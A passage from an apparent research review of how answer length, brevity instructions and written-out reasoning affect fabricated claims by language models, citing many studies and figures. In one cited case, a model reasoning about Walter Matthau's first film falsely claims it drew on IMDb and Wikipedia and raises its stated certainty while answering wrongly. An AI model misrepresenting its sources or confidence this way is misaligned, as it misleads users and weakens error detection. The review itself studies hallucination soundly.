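Here xₜ is the mark for claim t, and x̄ is the average mark in that answer. The correlation between neighbouring claims was about 0.1 for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B. It was close to zero for claims further apart. The small correlation between neighbours does not prove that one error caused the next, because neighbouring claims often concern the same event.

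They then made some of the facts in the first sentence of each biography false and had GPT-4o write the rest. In one case, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth to July 14, 1943.

| First sentence | Precision of first sentence | Second sentence | All sentences after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| With planted errors | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The planted errors barely affected the later text. But the test was mild, because most of the claims in the altered sentences were still true, and a wrong date of birth is unlikely to make a model get an actor's films wrong.

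To test the effect of a long preceding text, Zhao and colleagues asked for biographies in two sections. The first covered the person's early life or personal life in 100 to 500 words, and the second always covered their career in 200 words. The precision of the career section went from 92.5% to 92.3% as the early-life section grew, and from 92.5% to 92.8% as the personal-life section grew. A few hundred words of earlier text made no real difference. The experiment doesn't cover the many thousands of words that reasoning models can write before answering.

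The last test kept the total length the same but changed how much the model had to write about each topic. In one version, GPT-4o wrote about 400 words on a single topic from a person's life. In the other, it split 400 words equally between two topics. The answers were then combined so that both versions covered the same topics in the same number of words. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% when the model wrote on one topic at a time and 88.3% when it split the words between the two. For early life and personal life, it was 82.5% and 85.4%. Across the three pairs of topics tested, splitting the words raised precision by 2.25 to 2.86 points.

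Zhao and colleagues call this explanation "facts exhaustion". The model first gives the facts it produces most reliably, then fills the remaining space with less certain details. This is the best supported of the three explanations, since precision fell when the model had to write more about a topic but not when its answer merely followed more text. The evidence is indirect, however, because the experiment did not measure which facts about each person GPT-4o could reliably produce. One of the paper's examples fits the explanation poorly. The 100-word biography of Nisar Ahmad Kakru, an Indian judge, correctly dates his appointment as chief justice of a state high court to February 2010, but the 200-word version gives 2009. Since the model produced the right year in the shorter answer, it had not run out of facts on this point.

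Models that describe images show a similar pattern. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, found that invented objects mostly appeared late in a description. They then gave the models less to describe, either by cropping each image to about a third of its area or by supplying two sentences about it and asking for other details. Both changes made invented objects appear earlier. Length alone can't explain this shift, but it would make sense if models start inventing objects when they run out of ones they recognise.

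When a model edits a doctor's reply to a patient, the details missing from the reply are not in the model's training data. In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), models edited such replies to make them more empathetic. Replies of fewer than 200 characters ended up with 1.45 to 1.90 times as many facts on average, depending on the model, while the number of facts in replies of more than 600 characters hardly changed. For every model except Gemini-2.5-Flash, precision was 12 to 23 percentage points lower on the short replies than on the long ones. Mistral's was 65% on short replies and 88% on long ones. Gemini also added facts to short replies, but its precision stayed between 90% and 95%, so pressure to add text does not always lead to fabrication.

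### Do errors snowball?

Earlier work had suggested that one false statement leads to more. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of questions. The models often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with at least one false claim. When asked about such claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. This suggests that many of the false claims resulted from the answer already given rather than from a lack of knowledge. For instance, a model that begins its answer to the Bach question with "Yes" might go on to say that Beethoven was born in 1740, even if it gives 1770 when asked only for the date.

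This result is compatible with the biography experiment. An explanation has to agree with the answer it supports, but a model can get an actor's date of birth wrong and still list his films correctly. So an early error should spread mainly to claims that depend on it.

More recent evidence on factual questions seems at first to show that snowballing is general. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) wrote five questions on each of 600 topics for *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. They gave the questions to 16 models with 1 to 12 billion weights, one at a time and all five together. Almost all the models were more accurate when answering one question at a time. In the combined answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first question to 30.1% on the fifth.

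Facts exhaustion can't easily explain why a model gets a fact right when asked for it alone but wrong in a combined answer, because the questions determine which facts it must give. Something about answering several questions at once makes the model worse at recalling facts. The decline in accuracy from the first question to the fifth is harder to interpret, because a language model wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles and later ones may have asked for more obscure details.

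Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found runs of right and wrong answers. After four correct answers in a row, accuracy rose from a baseline of 30% to 57%. After three errors in a row, it fell from 45% to 24%. They take this as confirmation of snowballing, but differences between topics could produce the same pattern. Half their topics came from the most-viewed Wikipedia pages and half from the least-viewed. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right on well-known topics and 10% on obscure ones, and no answer affects the next. Its overall accuracy is 45%, but after three straight errors it is only about 11%, because the topic is almost certainly obscure. The correlation that Zhao and colleagues used avoids much of this problem by subtracting the average for each answer, which may be why they found so little sign of errors spreading.

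In a multi-step calculation, later steps depend on earlier ones. If a model answers the library question by writing 4 × 12 = 46 and then subtracts 15 correctly, it gets 31 instead of 33. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models recover from such errors on competition mathematics. They had two models continue from a first reasoning step that contained the text of a correct solution, without the sentences that stated the final answer outright. In a second version, they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared.

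| Model | Accuracy after a correct first step | Accuracy after an altered first step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

The models often failed to correct the error. But the altered "first step" was a nearly complete solution with a wrong result, so the experiment is better evidence of how models treat a supplied conclusion than of how they handle a small early mistake. Liao and colleagues found that the performance of eight models fell by at most 11.4% on a separate set of questions with flawed first steps.

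*Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) instead inserted a wrong number at different points in solutions to GSM8K's arithmetic problems. An error in the last of four steps lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 51.7%, while one in the second step lowered it by 14.6%. Both studies suggest that a mistake matters most when it is close to the answer in position or content. The early errors that did so much harm in the competition problems were also errors in the final result, which may explain why the studies seem to disagree about whether early or late errors do more damage. An error further from the answer leaves more opportunity for correction. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that errors in competition problems often began early and spread through steps that looked consistent, but that a small reasoning model could sometimes recover from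 the same point.

Some evidence suggests that errors also spread in factual research. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) examined systems that search for information and write reports over many steps. In the Gemini and OpenAI systems, more than 57% of the errors that led to later ones occurred in the first third of the work. An open-source system had fewer of these early errors and a larger share of late errors. The study inferred these links from the logical relations between claims, so the earlier errors may not have caused the later ones.

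In a worked answer to a multi-step factual question, only some errors can spread in this way. The conclusion of the verbose Bach answer depends on the two dates, but no other part of the answer depends on when he started working in Leipzig.

### Wrong answers tend to be longer

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared the lengths of right and wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three sets of short factual questions, using GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers. Wrong answers tended to be longer and varied more in length. The paper also tested how well length identified wrong answers compared with semantic entropy, a more complex method that checks whether a model's repeated answers agree in meaning.

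The scores below come from prompts with five demonstrations. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.69 for length means a randomly chosen wrong answer is longer than a randomly chosen right one about 69% of the time.

| Signal | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.73 |

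Length is thus a useful warning sign of errors, but the result doesn't show that writing more causes them. A hard question can make a model more likely to be wrong and also more likely to add qualifications or background. The study also counted refusals as wrong answers, and a polite refusal is usually much longer than a name or a date. It suggests that early mistakes lead to more mistakes and make the answer longer, which is plausible, but it did not test this.

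Some measures of error also penalise length directly. ROUGE, for example, compares the words in an answer with those in a reference answer, and studies often count any score below 0.3 as wrong. Suppose the question is when Bach died and the reference answer is "1750". The answer "Bach died in 1750" scores 0.4 and passes. "Johann Sebastian Bach, the German composer, died in Leipzig in 1750" scores about 0.17 and fails, although it is equally correct. *The Illusion of Progress* showed the problem by repeating sentences in Mistral's answers. With ROUGE as the standard of correctness, four repetitions raised the apparent success of error detection on one set of questions from 0.85 to 0.96, although the facts in the answers had not changed. The scores in the table above do not have this flaw because a language model judged the answers by their meaning.

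Length can also distort comparisons of writing styles. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) measured the faithfulness of answers, meaning how well the retrieved passages supported them. Concise answers scored higher than verbose ones, but verbose answers scored higher after an adjustment for length, so brevity explained the original advantage better than more careful use of the passages did. The correlation between length and faithfulness was −0.56 on SQuAD v2, a set of reading questions that includes some the passages can't answer. It was about −0.25 on two sets of questions that require linking several facts, where the samples were too small to rule out chance. Even the stronger correlation might have arisen partly because unanswerable questions prompted longer answers.

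### When brief answers are less truthful

The strongest evidence against brevity comes from questions with false assumptions. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models without special reasoning training on questions drawn from satirical news in English, French and Spanish. One question was which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party wins the elections. No such plan exists, but one model named Italy and described a secret agreement between the two governments. A model passed a question if it rejected the premise, said it knew of no such event, or made clear that the question was satirical.

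Each model gave about 430 answers under ordinary instructions and 446 under instructions to be brief, such as "in a few words". Asking for brevity significantly reduced resistance to misinformation, by up to 20%, in 11 of the 17 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral Large. It had no significant effect on the other six, which included GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Max.

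Giskard, the company behind the test, suggests in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) that models told to be brief accept false premises because correcting them usually takes more words. The experiment did not test this explanation, and a correction can be short. If someone asks which sonata Bach played for Beethoven, a model can reply, "None. Bach died before Beethoven was born." The models may instead have interpreted the instruction as a request for just a name or a date. In that case, explicitly allowing short corrections might avoid much of the problem.

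Giskard later added models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to its benchmark. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025) reports that reasoning models were better than other models at rejecting false claims that users stated openly, but no better when a question contained a false premise. It reports no new comparison of brief and ordinary instructions, so the effect of brevity on these newer models remains unclear.

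The result for false premises is consistent with the biography experiment. A shorter biography can omit uncertain facts and still do what the user asked. But when a question rests on a false premise, a shorter answer may leave out the correction that would make it accurate.

Brevity can also remove useful content from answers to sound questions. *BenchOverflow* (2026) used prompts that tend to produce very long answers and added a reminder to be concise. The reminder shortened the answers but lowered the share that were fully correct. For several models, including Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen-3-8B, the main change was from complete answers to partial ones, which suggests that the reminder mostly removed supporting details.

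In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) gave 31 models 1,485 problems in arithmetic, science, commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension, then retested seven models on the 115 problems where small models had done better than large ones. Prompts that asked for brief answers, with limits such as 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension, raised the large models' accuracy by 26.3 points, from 40.2%, and lowered the small models' accuracy by 3.1 points, from 84.4%.

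The selection of problems makes the gain look larger than it would be in ordinary use. Large models had done poorly on these problems with the original prompt, so almost any other prompt would probably have improved their scores. The test also doesn't measure the effect of brevity on the other 92% of the problems, where it might have hurt. The benefits differed by task within the selected group. On GSM8K, large models went from 13.1 points behind the small ones to 7.7 points ahead, though this result rests on only 13 problems. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the gap between small and large models grew slightly, from 23.5 to 24.3 points.

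Hakim also tried prompts that allowed only a final answer. Both large and small models were less accurate with these than with the brief prompts, so some reasoning helped. He scored only final answers, so his results don't show whether the brief explanations also contained fewer false claims.

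## Do examples with written-out reasoning lead models to make things up?

When a prompt includes worked reasoning, models usually write out reasoning of their own, and on factual questions some of it is invented. This doesn't show that the examples cause the errors, because a model that answers without reasoning may be wrong just as often. There is also no direct evidence that long examples lead to more invention than short ones. The best-known studies, from 2022 and 2023, compare reasoning with no reasoning, or familiar facts with unfamiliar ones.

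### Explaining answers about a supplied text

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, come closest to following the whole chain from demonstration to fabrication. They put short explanations in the demonstrations, then checked both the model's answers and the explanations it wrote. All three of their tasks supply a text, so a reader can check most factual claims against it:

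- Synth is an artificial puzzle. Eight short sentences state, for example, that Mary hangs out with Danielle and that Danielle is a student, and the model must say who hangs out with a student.
- AdvHotpot asks questions that link facts from two paragraphs, with two misleading paragraphs mixed in.
- E-SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

Some prompts put the explanation before the answer, as in a chain of thought, and others put the answer first. An explanation-first demonstration from Synth begins "Because Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle" and then gives the answer, Mary. The table shows accuracy averaged over three to five selections of demonstrations.

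| Model | Explanation | Synth | AdvHotpot | E-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | None | 40.5% | 49.7% | 44.0% |
| OPT-175B | Before the answer | 29.6% | 52.6% | 39.3% |
| OPT-175B | After the answer | 40.2% | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| GPT-3 | None | 49.5% | 49.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-3 | Before the answer | 47.1% | 54.1% | 40.4% |
| GPT-3 | After the answer | 51.3% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| InstructGPT | None | 54.8% | 53.2% | 56.8% |
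| InstructGPT | Before the answer | 58.5% | 58.2% | 41.8% |
| InstructGPT | After the answer | 53.6% | 51.5% | 59.4% |
| text-davinci-002 | None | 72.0% | 77.7% | 69.1% |
| text-davinci-002 | Before the answer | 86.9% | 82.4% | 75.6% |
| text-davinci-002 | After the answer | 81.1% | 77.2% | 69.4% |

(The text of the paper gives InstructGPT's gain on AdvHotpot as 56.8 to 59.4, but those figures belong to E-SNLI.)

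Only text-davinci-002 scored higher on every task when it explained before answering, by 5 to 15 points. On AdvHotpot, all four models gained 3 to 5 points, but scores there also varied by 2 to 7 points depending on which demonstrations were used. On E-SNLI, explaining first lowered the other three models' scores by 3 to 15 points. These results are much weaker than the gains chain-of-thought demonstrations had produced on arithmetic.

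Tests on later models did not settle which order is better. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on five sets of questions about texts. Asking for supporting evidence raised accuracy by 3 to 8 points on two of the sets and made little difference on the others. Where the order mattered for GPT-4, it mostly did better when it answered first. The order made no significant difference for Gemini.

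### True explanations and false ones

Ye and Durrett checked whether the supplied text supported each explanation (factuality) and whether the model's answer followed from the explanation (consistency).

One AdvHotpot question asks how many chapters Yōko Shōji's best-known manga has. The prompt correctly links her to *Seito Shokun!* and gives the number 24 for that series, but it also includes a misleading paragraph that gives 64 for a different title. InstructGPT identified the right series but attached the other title's number to it, falsely writing that it "has 64 chapters" and answering 64.

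Another answer had correct facts but the wrong conclusion. Asked whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older, the model stated that Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Johnson in 1808, then chose Atzerodt.

The next table covers the two tasks on which the researchers could judge factuality. Each row comes from 250 questions and one set of demonstrations, so accuracy differs slightly from the averages above.

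| Model and task | Explanation | Correct answers | Factual explanations | Consistent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, AdvHotpot | Before | 62.0% | 79.6% | 91.2% |
| InstructGPT, AdvHotpot | After | 54.0% | 69.2% | 82.0% |
| InstructGPT, Synth | Before | 58.4% | 72.8% | 64.8% |
| InstructGPT, Synth | After | 54.8% | 51.6% | 95.2% |
| OPT-175B, Synth | Before | 30.0% | 77.2% | 47.2% |
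| OPT-175B, Synth | After | 39.6% | 64.0% | 81.2% |
| GPT-3, Synth | Before | 46.8% | 59.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-3, Synth | After | 52.4% | 52.4% | 83.2% |
| text-davinci-002, Synth | Before | 86.0% | 91.6% | 85.2% |
| text-davinci-002, Synth | After | 81.6% | 83.2% | 96.4% |

In all five comparisons, explanations written before the answer were factual more often than those written after it, by 7 to 21 points. This is probably because an explanation written afterwards has to fit the answer, even a wrong one. Suppose the Synth text also states that James hangs out with Thomas, who is a plumber. A model that has already answered "James" can justify its answer only by writing that Thomas is a student. The high consistency of the later explanations on Synth fits this account, as does Zhang and colleagues' finding that models support wrong answers with claims they can recognise as false. Reasoning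 before the answer therefore seems to produce fewer false statements than the same amount of explanation after it.

The explanations in the demonstrations were short, with only one sentence for Synth and two steps for AdvHotpot. For AdvHotpot, Ye and Durrett considered using the supporting sentences from the paragraphs, but found them usually too wordy and sometimes incomplete, so they wrote their own. InstructGPT still gave a false explanation for a fifth of the AdvHotpot questions, even though the correct facts were in the prompt. Short demonstrations therefore do not prevent fabrication, though nobody tested whether longer ones would increase it.

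### False explanations as a warning sign

A false explanation usually came with a wrong answer. For InstructGPT on AdvHotpot, with the explanation first, the published percentages imply these counts:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual explanation | 152 | 47 |
| False explanation | 3 | 48 |

Of the 51 answers with a false explanation, 48 were wrong. Factual explanations were a less reliable sign of a right answer, since about a quarter of those answers were wrong too. In some settings, false explanations were also a weaker sign of a wrong answer. When InstructGPT explained before answering on Synth, about 65% of its false explanations came with wrong answers, compared with 86% when it explained afterwards.

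Ye and Durrett used this pattern to filter answers on Synth. They took InstructGPT's five most likely answers, each followed by its explanation, and went down the list until they reached an explanation whose two statements both matched sentences in the text. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%.

Real paragraphs rarely allow exact matching, so for AdvHotpot they scored each sentence of an explanation by its overlap with the best-matching paragraph:

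score = words shared with the paragraph / words in the sentence

Each explanation received the score of its lowest-scoring sentence. For example, "Seito Shokun! has 64 chapters" scores 60% because three of its five words appear in the paragraph about that series. With the correct number, 24, it would score 80%. The method can detect a wrong number, but it would also penalise a true sentence that used different words from the paragraph.

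A small statistical model then combined this score with InstructGPT's own confidence. On E-SNLI, where overlap is only a rough measure of truth, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 68.5% with 128 labelled examples. A correction that used confidence alone reached 65.4%, so the explanations accounted for about 3 points of the gain.

Gekhman and colleagues found a similar link in a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, when it answered from memory. They had it answer short factual questions 100 times each, with no demonstrations, and used web search to check every fact in its reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, whose questions follow simple templates, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

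Question difficulty could explain why false facts and wrong answers occur together, but a gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. Keeping only reasoning that stated facts and got them all right would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on the first set and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the second. These gains are far smaller than the one on Synth, where the two statements in a correct explanation determine the answer.

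### Answering from memory

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, tested PaLM 540B on HotpotQA, whose questions link facts from two or more Wikipedia articles. They gave the model no supporting text. The prompt contained six examples. In one version, the examples showed only reasoning and an answer. In the other, called ReAct, the examples alternated reasoning with Wikipedia searches, and the model could run its own searches.

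The researchers then read 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from each method. The table shows what they found.

| Answers | Finding | Reasoning only | Reasoning with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Sound reasoning and facts | 86% | 94% |
| Correct | Invented reasoning or facts | 14% | 6% |
| Incorrect | Invented reasoning or facts | 56% | 0% |
| Incorrect | Faulty reasoning | 16% | 47% |
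| Incorrect | Unhelpful search results | – | 23% |
| Incorrect | Right answer in different words | 28% | 29% |

The difference among incorrect answers is large, at 28 of 50 against none. The difference among correct answers is 7 of 50 against 3, which could easily be chance. Since 29.4% of all the reasoning-only answers were correct, the samples imply that about 44% of all its answers contained invented material:

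0.294 × 14% + 0.706 × 56% ≈ 44%

Search did not make the model more accurate on HotpotQA, where it scored 27.4% with search. The model sometimes repeated the same thoughts and searches without making progress, and unhelpful results misled it. On FEVER, a set of claims to verify, search raised accuracy from 56.3% to 60.9%.

The comparison with search shows that a model invents less when it can look facts up. Testing whether the written reasoning caused the inventions requires a comparison with demonstrations that had no reasoning. With those, PaLM scored 28.7% on HotpotQA and 57.1% on FEVER, within a point of its scores with reasoning. The reasoning therefore showed readers many more false statements but hardly changed the number of wrong answers. Some of the invented facts may have revealed gaps in the model's knowledge that led to wrong answers with or without written reasoning.

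### Facts the model does not know

A correct example can contain facts the model doesn't know, and several such examples might encourage it to guess. Lee, Atreya and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge*. They treated an example as known if the model had answered it correctly when tested, and as unknown otherwise.

Their main tasks, AmbigQA, QAMPARI and QUEST, ask factual questions with several correct answers. The demonstrations for these tasks listed answers without reasoning. A half-known set contained questions for which the model could produce roughly half the answers. The researchers also tested GSM8K's arithmetic problems and RTE and SNLI, two tasks similar to E-SNLI. For these three, half-known sets mixed three known and three unknown examples. The table gives accuracy for these three tasks and F1, explained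 below, for the others.

| Task | Model | Unknown | Half-known | Known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Llama 2 13B | 17.2 | 18.5 | 18.3 |
| AmbigQA | GPT-3.5 | 20.3 | 21.6 | 21.3 |
| QAMPARI | Llama 2 13B | 10.9 | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| QAMPARI | GPT-3.5 | 14.8 | 15.5 | 15.3 |
| QUEST | Llama 2 13B | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| QUEST | GPT-3.5 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 33.1 | 36.4 | 32.0 |
| RTE | Llama 2 13B | 72.2 | 79.8 | 79.1 |
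| SNLI | Llama 2 13B | 62.7 | 71.0 | 68.6 |

Half-known examples scored highest in every row, though known examples scored slightly higher in two of them when answers were matched more loosely. Unknown examples did worse than known ones in six of the nine rows and better in three. Lee and colleagues write in their abstract that unknown examples lower performance, possibly because they encourage hallucination. In the body of the paper, they report no clear winner between known and unknown examples, which matches the table better.

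The explanation about hallucination is also untested, because F1 combines precision and recall, here counted over the answers in each list, and the two can move in opposite directions:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a question has four correct answers. One model lists two of them and nothing else, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%. A second model lists all four along with four wrong ones, so its precision is 50% and its recall is 100%. Both have an F1 of 67%. A drop in F1 after unknown examples could therefore come from more guessing or from more caution.

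Results on the other tasks give a reason to doubt the explanation. Unknown examples lowered scores most on RTE and SNLI, by 6 to 7 points compared with known ones. In those tasks the model only labels text it is given, so it has no facts to recall or invent. The unknown examples, which the model got wrong, may have been unusual or badly labelled, which would make them poor demonstrations for other reasons.

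A separate experiment by Lee and colleagues is more informative about how demonstrations affect false answers. It changed only the order of the answers in the demonstrations. When the lists were alphabetical, Llama 2 alphabetized its own answers far more often. It also gave about 1.5 more answers per question than after randomly ordered lists. On the QAMPARI test questions, precision fell from 25.2% to 23.5% while recall rose from 10.9% to 11.8%. On QUEST's development questions, precision fell from 23.9% to 20.5% and recall barely changed.

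A feature of the demonstrations unrelated to facts made the model write more, and a larger share of what it wrote was wrong. Longer biographies show a similar drop in precision. The scoring somewhat overstates the number of false answers because it required an exact match with the reference. GPT-3.5 did not show the same loss of precision with alphabetical lists. None of these demonstrations contained reasoning.

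### Reasoning can make errors harder to detect

Software can look for likely fabrications without consulting an outside source. Some methods use the probability the model assigned to its own words, others ask the model how sure it is, and others compare several answers to the same question. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested whether such methods still work when a model reasons before answering. Their prompts included instructions such as "Think about it step by step" but no few-shot examples.

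The first experiments used multiple-choice questions and measured how well the probability of the chosen option separated right answers from wrong ones. On this detection score, 50 means chance. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, reasoning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 80.8% to 91.6% but lowered the detection score from 80.0 to 76.1. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, accuracy rose from 90.5% to 97.7% and the detection score fell from 86.0 to 77.4. With reasoning, the model became more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

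The main experiments covered three sets of factual questions and a summarization task, and accuracy mostly rose again. The researchers combined these tasks with four models, three reasoning instructions, eight detection methods and two ways of judging correctness, for 768 settings. Detection became worse in 440 of them, or 57%. If reasoning had no effect, about half would get worse by chance, so this is a moderate tendency and not a general failure. The count also doesn't show how large each change was.

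In one case, a model was asked to name Walter Matthau's first film. When it reasoned, it claimed that its answer drew on reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, though it had consulted neither. The answer was wrong, but the model's stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated sampling still gave some sign that the answer was unreliable, because the correct title, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of 15 answers in one test and 1 of 20 in another.

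Cheng and colleagues' counts only partly support their conclusion that methods which compare repeated answers hold up best. Detection got worse in 48 of 96 settings for one such method and 56 for another, compared with 68 for a method that has the model check its own sentences. But it got worse in only 41 for a method that examines the model's attention patterns.

Part of the decline may occur because reasoning removes the errors that are easiest to detect. If a model corrects the mistakes it was least sure of, the remaining ones will be harder to detect even if the model is no more certain of them than before. Reasoning can also make an individual error harder to detect, as in the Matthau example, where the stated certainty rose while the answer stayed wrong.

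Ye and Durrett, who found that explanations expose wrong answers, compared each explanation with a supplied text, whereas Cheng and colleagues chose detectors that use no outside evidence. This difference may explain why the two studies' results seem to conflict. Written reasoning gives a fact-checker more claims to look up, but it can make a false answer look more certain when a detector relies on the model's own confidence. Neither study tested how reasoning affects human readers, although Ye and Durrett warn that fluent explanations may deceive them.

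### Does more reasoning mean more fabrication in newer models?

Researchers can use reasoning models to study the effect of extra reasoning separately from that of examples. The results vary by model and type of question.

*HalluWorld* (2026) compared two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, with and without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning reduced both models' errors about details they could read directly from the material supplied, with Opus's error rate falling from 3.7% to 1.7%. But on questions about what would happen next, error rates rose from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus and from 19.7% to 24.0% for Sonnet. The paper suggests that careful rereading helps with the first kind of question, while the second leaves room for models to invent plausible intermediate events.

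In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), more reasoning on factual questions reduced false answers from Grok-3 mini and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. More reasoning increased false answers from GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model can give fewer false answers by declining to answer, so a reduction doesn't necessarily mean that it recalled more facts.

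*PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on questions they lack the knowledge to answer, found that reasoning models fabricated more than other models. However, allowing a reasoning model to reason more did not increase fabrication, and gpt-oss-20b fabricated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. How developers train these models may therefore matter more than the length of the reasoning.

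The effect of reasoning also seems to depend on whether the model has stored the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguished between facts that models had stored but failed to recall directly and facts they had not stored. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the first group in models designed to reason, but at most 20% of the second. A demonstration that prompts a model to write down related facts could thus help it recall a fact it has stored, but would help much less with one it hasn't.

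### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary the length of the reasoning in demonstrations and then count the fabricated claims in the model's answers. Several studies come close. Li and colleagues gave LittleLearner the same solved problems in long and short styles, but the problems were arithmetic, and they measured only accuracy and output length. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* checked concise, neutral and verbose answers to 50 questions for unsupported claims, but it set the style with instructions rather than demonstrations. The neutral instruction, which did not mention length, gave the best average score before adjustment for length.

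*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) used demonstrations that paraphrased each test problem and had the same method of solution. Repeating a demonstration to lengthen the prompt lowered accuracy, even though all the added text was relevant. The study also found that one model sometimes answered a question from the demonstrations instead of the test question. It did not measure fabrication, and repeating an example is different from making its reasoning wordier.

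*Med-HALT* (2023), another study of hallucination, varied the number of demonstrations but not their length. GPT-3.5 answered only 7.3% of its medical questions correctly with no demonstrations. Accuracy rose as the prompt included more of them, with smaller gains after the third. *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (2024), which compared open models on many tasks, reports that it did not explore even the number of demonstrations enough.

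A direct test could base its prompts on the two Bach answers given earlier. One prompt would contain terse answers with only the necessary dates, and another would contain verbose answers to the same questions, with added details such as birthplaces and jobs. A third would be as wordy as the second but add no outside facts, to separate the effect of extra words from that of extra claims. The test questions would include people about whom the model has a lot of information and people about whom it has very little.

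Researchers would then need to check every claim in the answers and report the number of false claims, the share of claims that were false, and the share of final conclusions that were right. If verbose examples raised the number of false claims but not the share, the model would be making more claims at the same error rate. If the share also rose, the examples would be leading the model to add details it has no reliable information about. Testing a prompt without reasoning would show how many of the wrong conclusions occur anyway.

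## Do long worked examples still help the models of 2025 and 2026?

On mathematics, worked examples no longer give most capable models a clear advantage over a plain instruction to reason, and long examples sometimes lower accuracy. Some reasoning models did improve as researchers added more examples to already large sets. There is much less evidence on factual questions. The main study of reasoning models and unanswerable questions gave the models no examples, so it covers the reasoning they write on their own.

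### From demonstrated to self-generated reasoning

In 2022, demonstrations were one of the main ways to get a model to write out its steps. Reasoning models do so without being asked. According to *Reasoning Shift*, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview writes an average of about 12,900 tokens of reasoning per question on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The demonstration about Roger's tennis balls is only a few dozen words long, so it can't teach such a model to reason at greater length, and a model that copied it closely would reason far less.

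Many chat models without a reasoning mode now also write out their steps after a short instruction, so a fair test has to compare demonstrations against that instruction. Some older experiments compared demonstrations only with other demonstrations or with prompts for a direct answer.

### Demonstrations mostly fixed the answer format

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on GSM8K and on MATH, the larger set of competition problems that includes MATH-500. They tested chat models from several families, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Every prompt, with or without demonstrations, told the model to reason step by step and use a typesetting command to box its final answer.

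Common scoring software for GSM8K ignores the boxed answer and takes the last number in the output. In one case, a model correctly boxed 6, but the software read its answer as 12. Demonstrations reduce this problem because they show the model how to end its answer. Cheng and colleagues changed the software to read the boxed answer instead. The table shows the results for the chat-tuned and untuned versions of Qwen2.5-72B.

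| Prompt | GSM8K, tuned | GSM8K, untuned | MATH, tuned | MATH, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight demonstrations | 95.8% | 90.5% | 81.3% | 75.8% |
| None, original scoring | 91.6% | 84.7% | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| None, corrected scoring | 95.8% | 90.3% | – | – |

Correcting the scoring removes almost all of the 4 to 6 points that demonstrations seemed to add on GSM8K. On MATH, the untuned model did score 5 points higher with demonstrations. But untuned models often repeated themselves or went on to generate new questions, so the demonstrations may have made its output more consistent without improving its mathematics.

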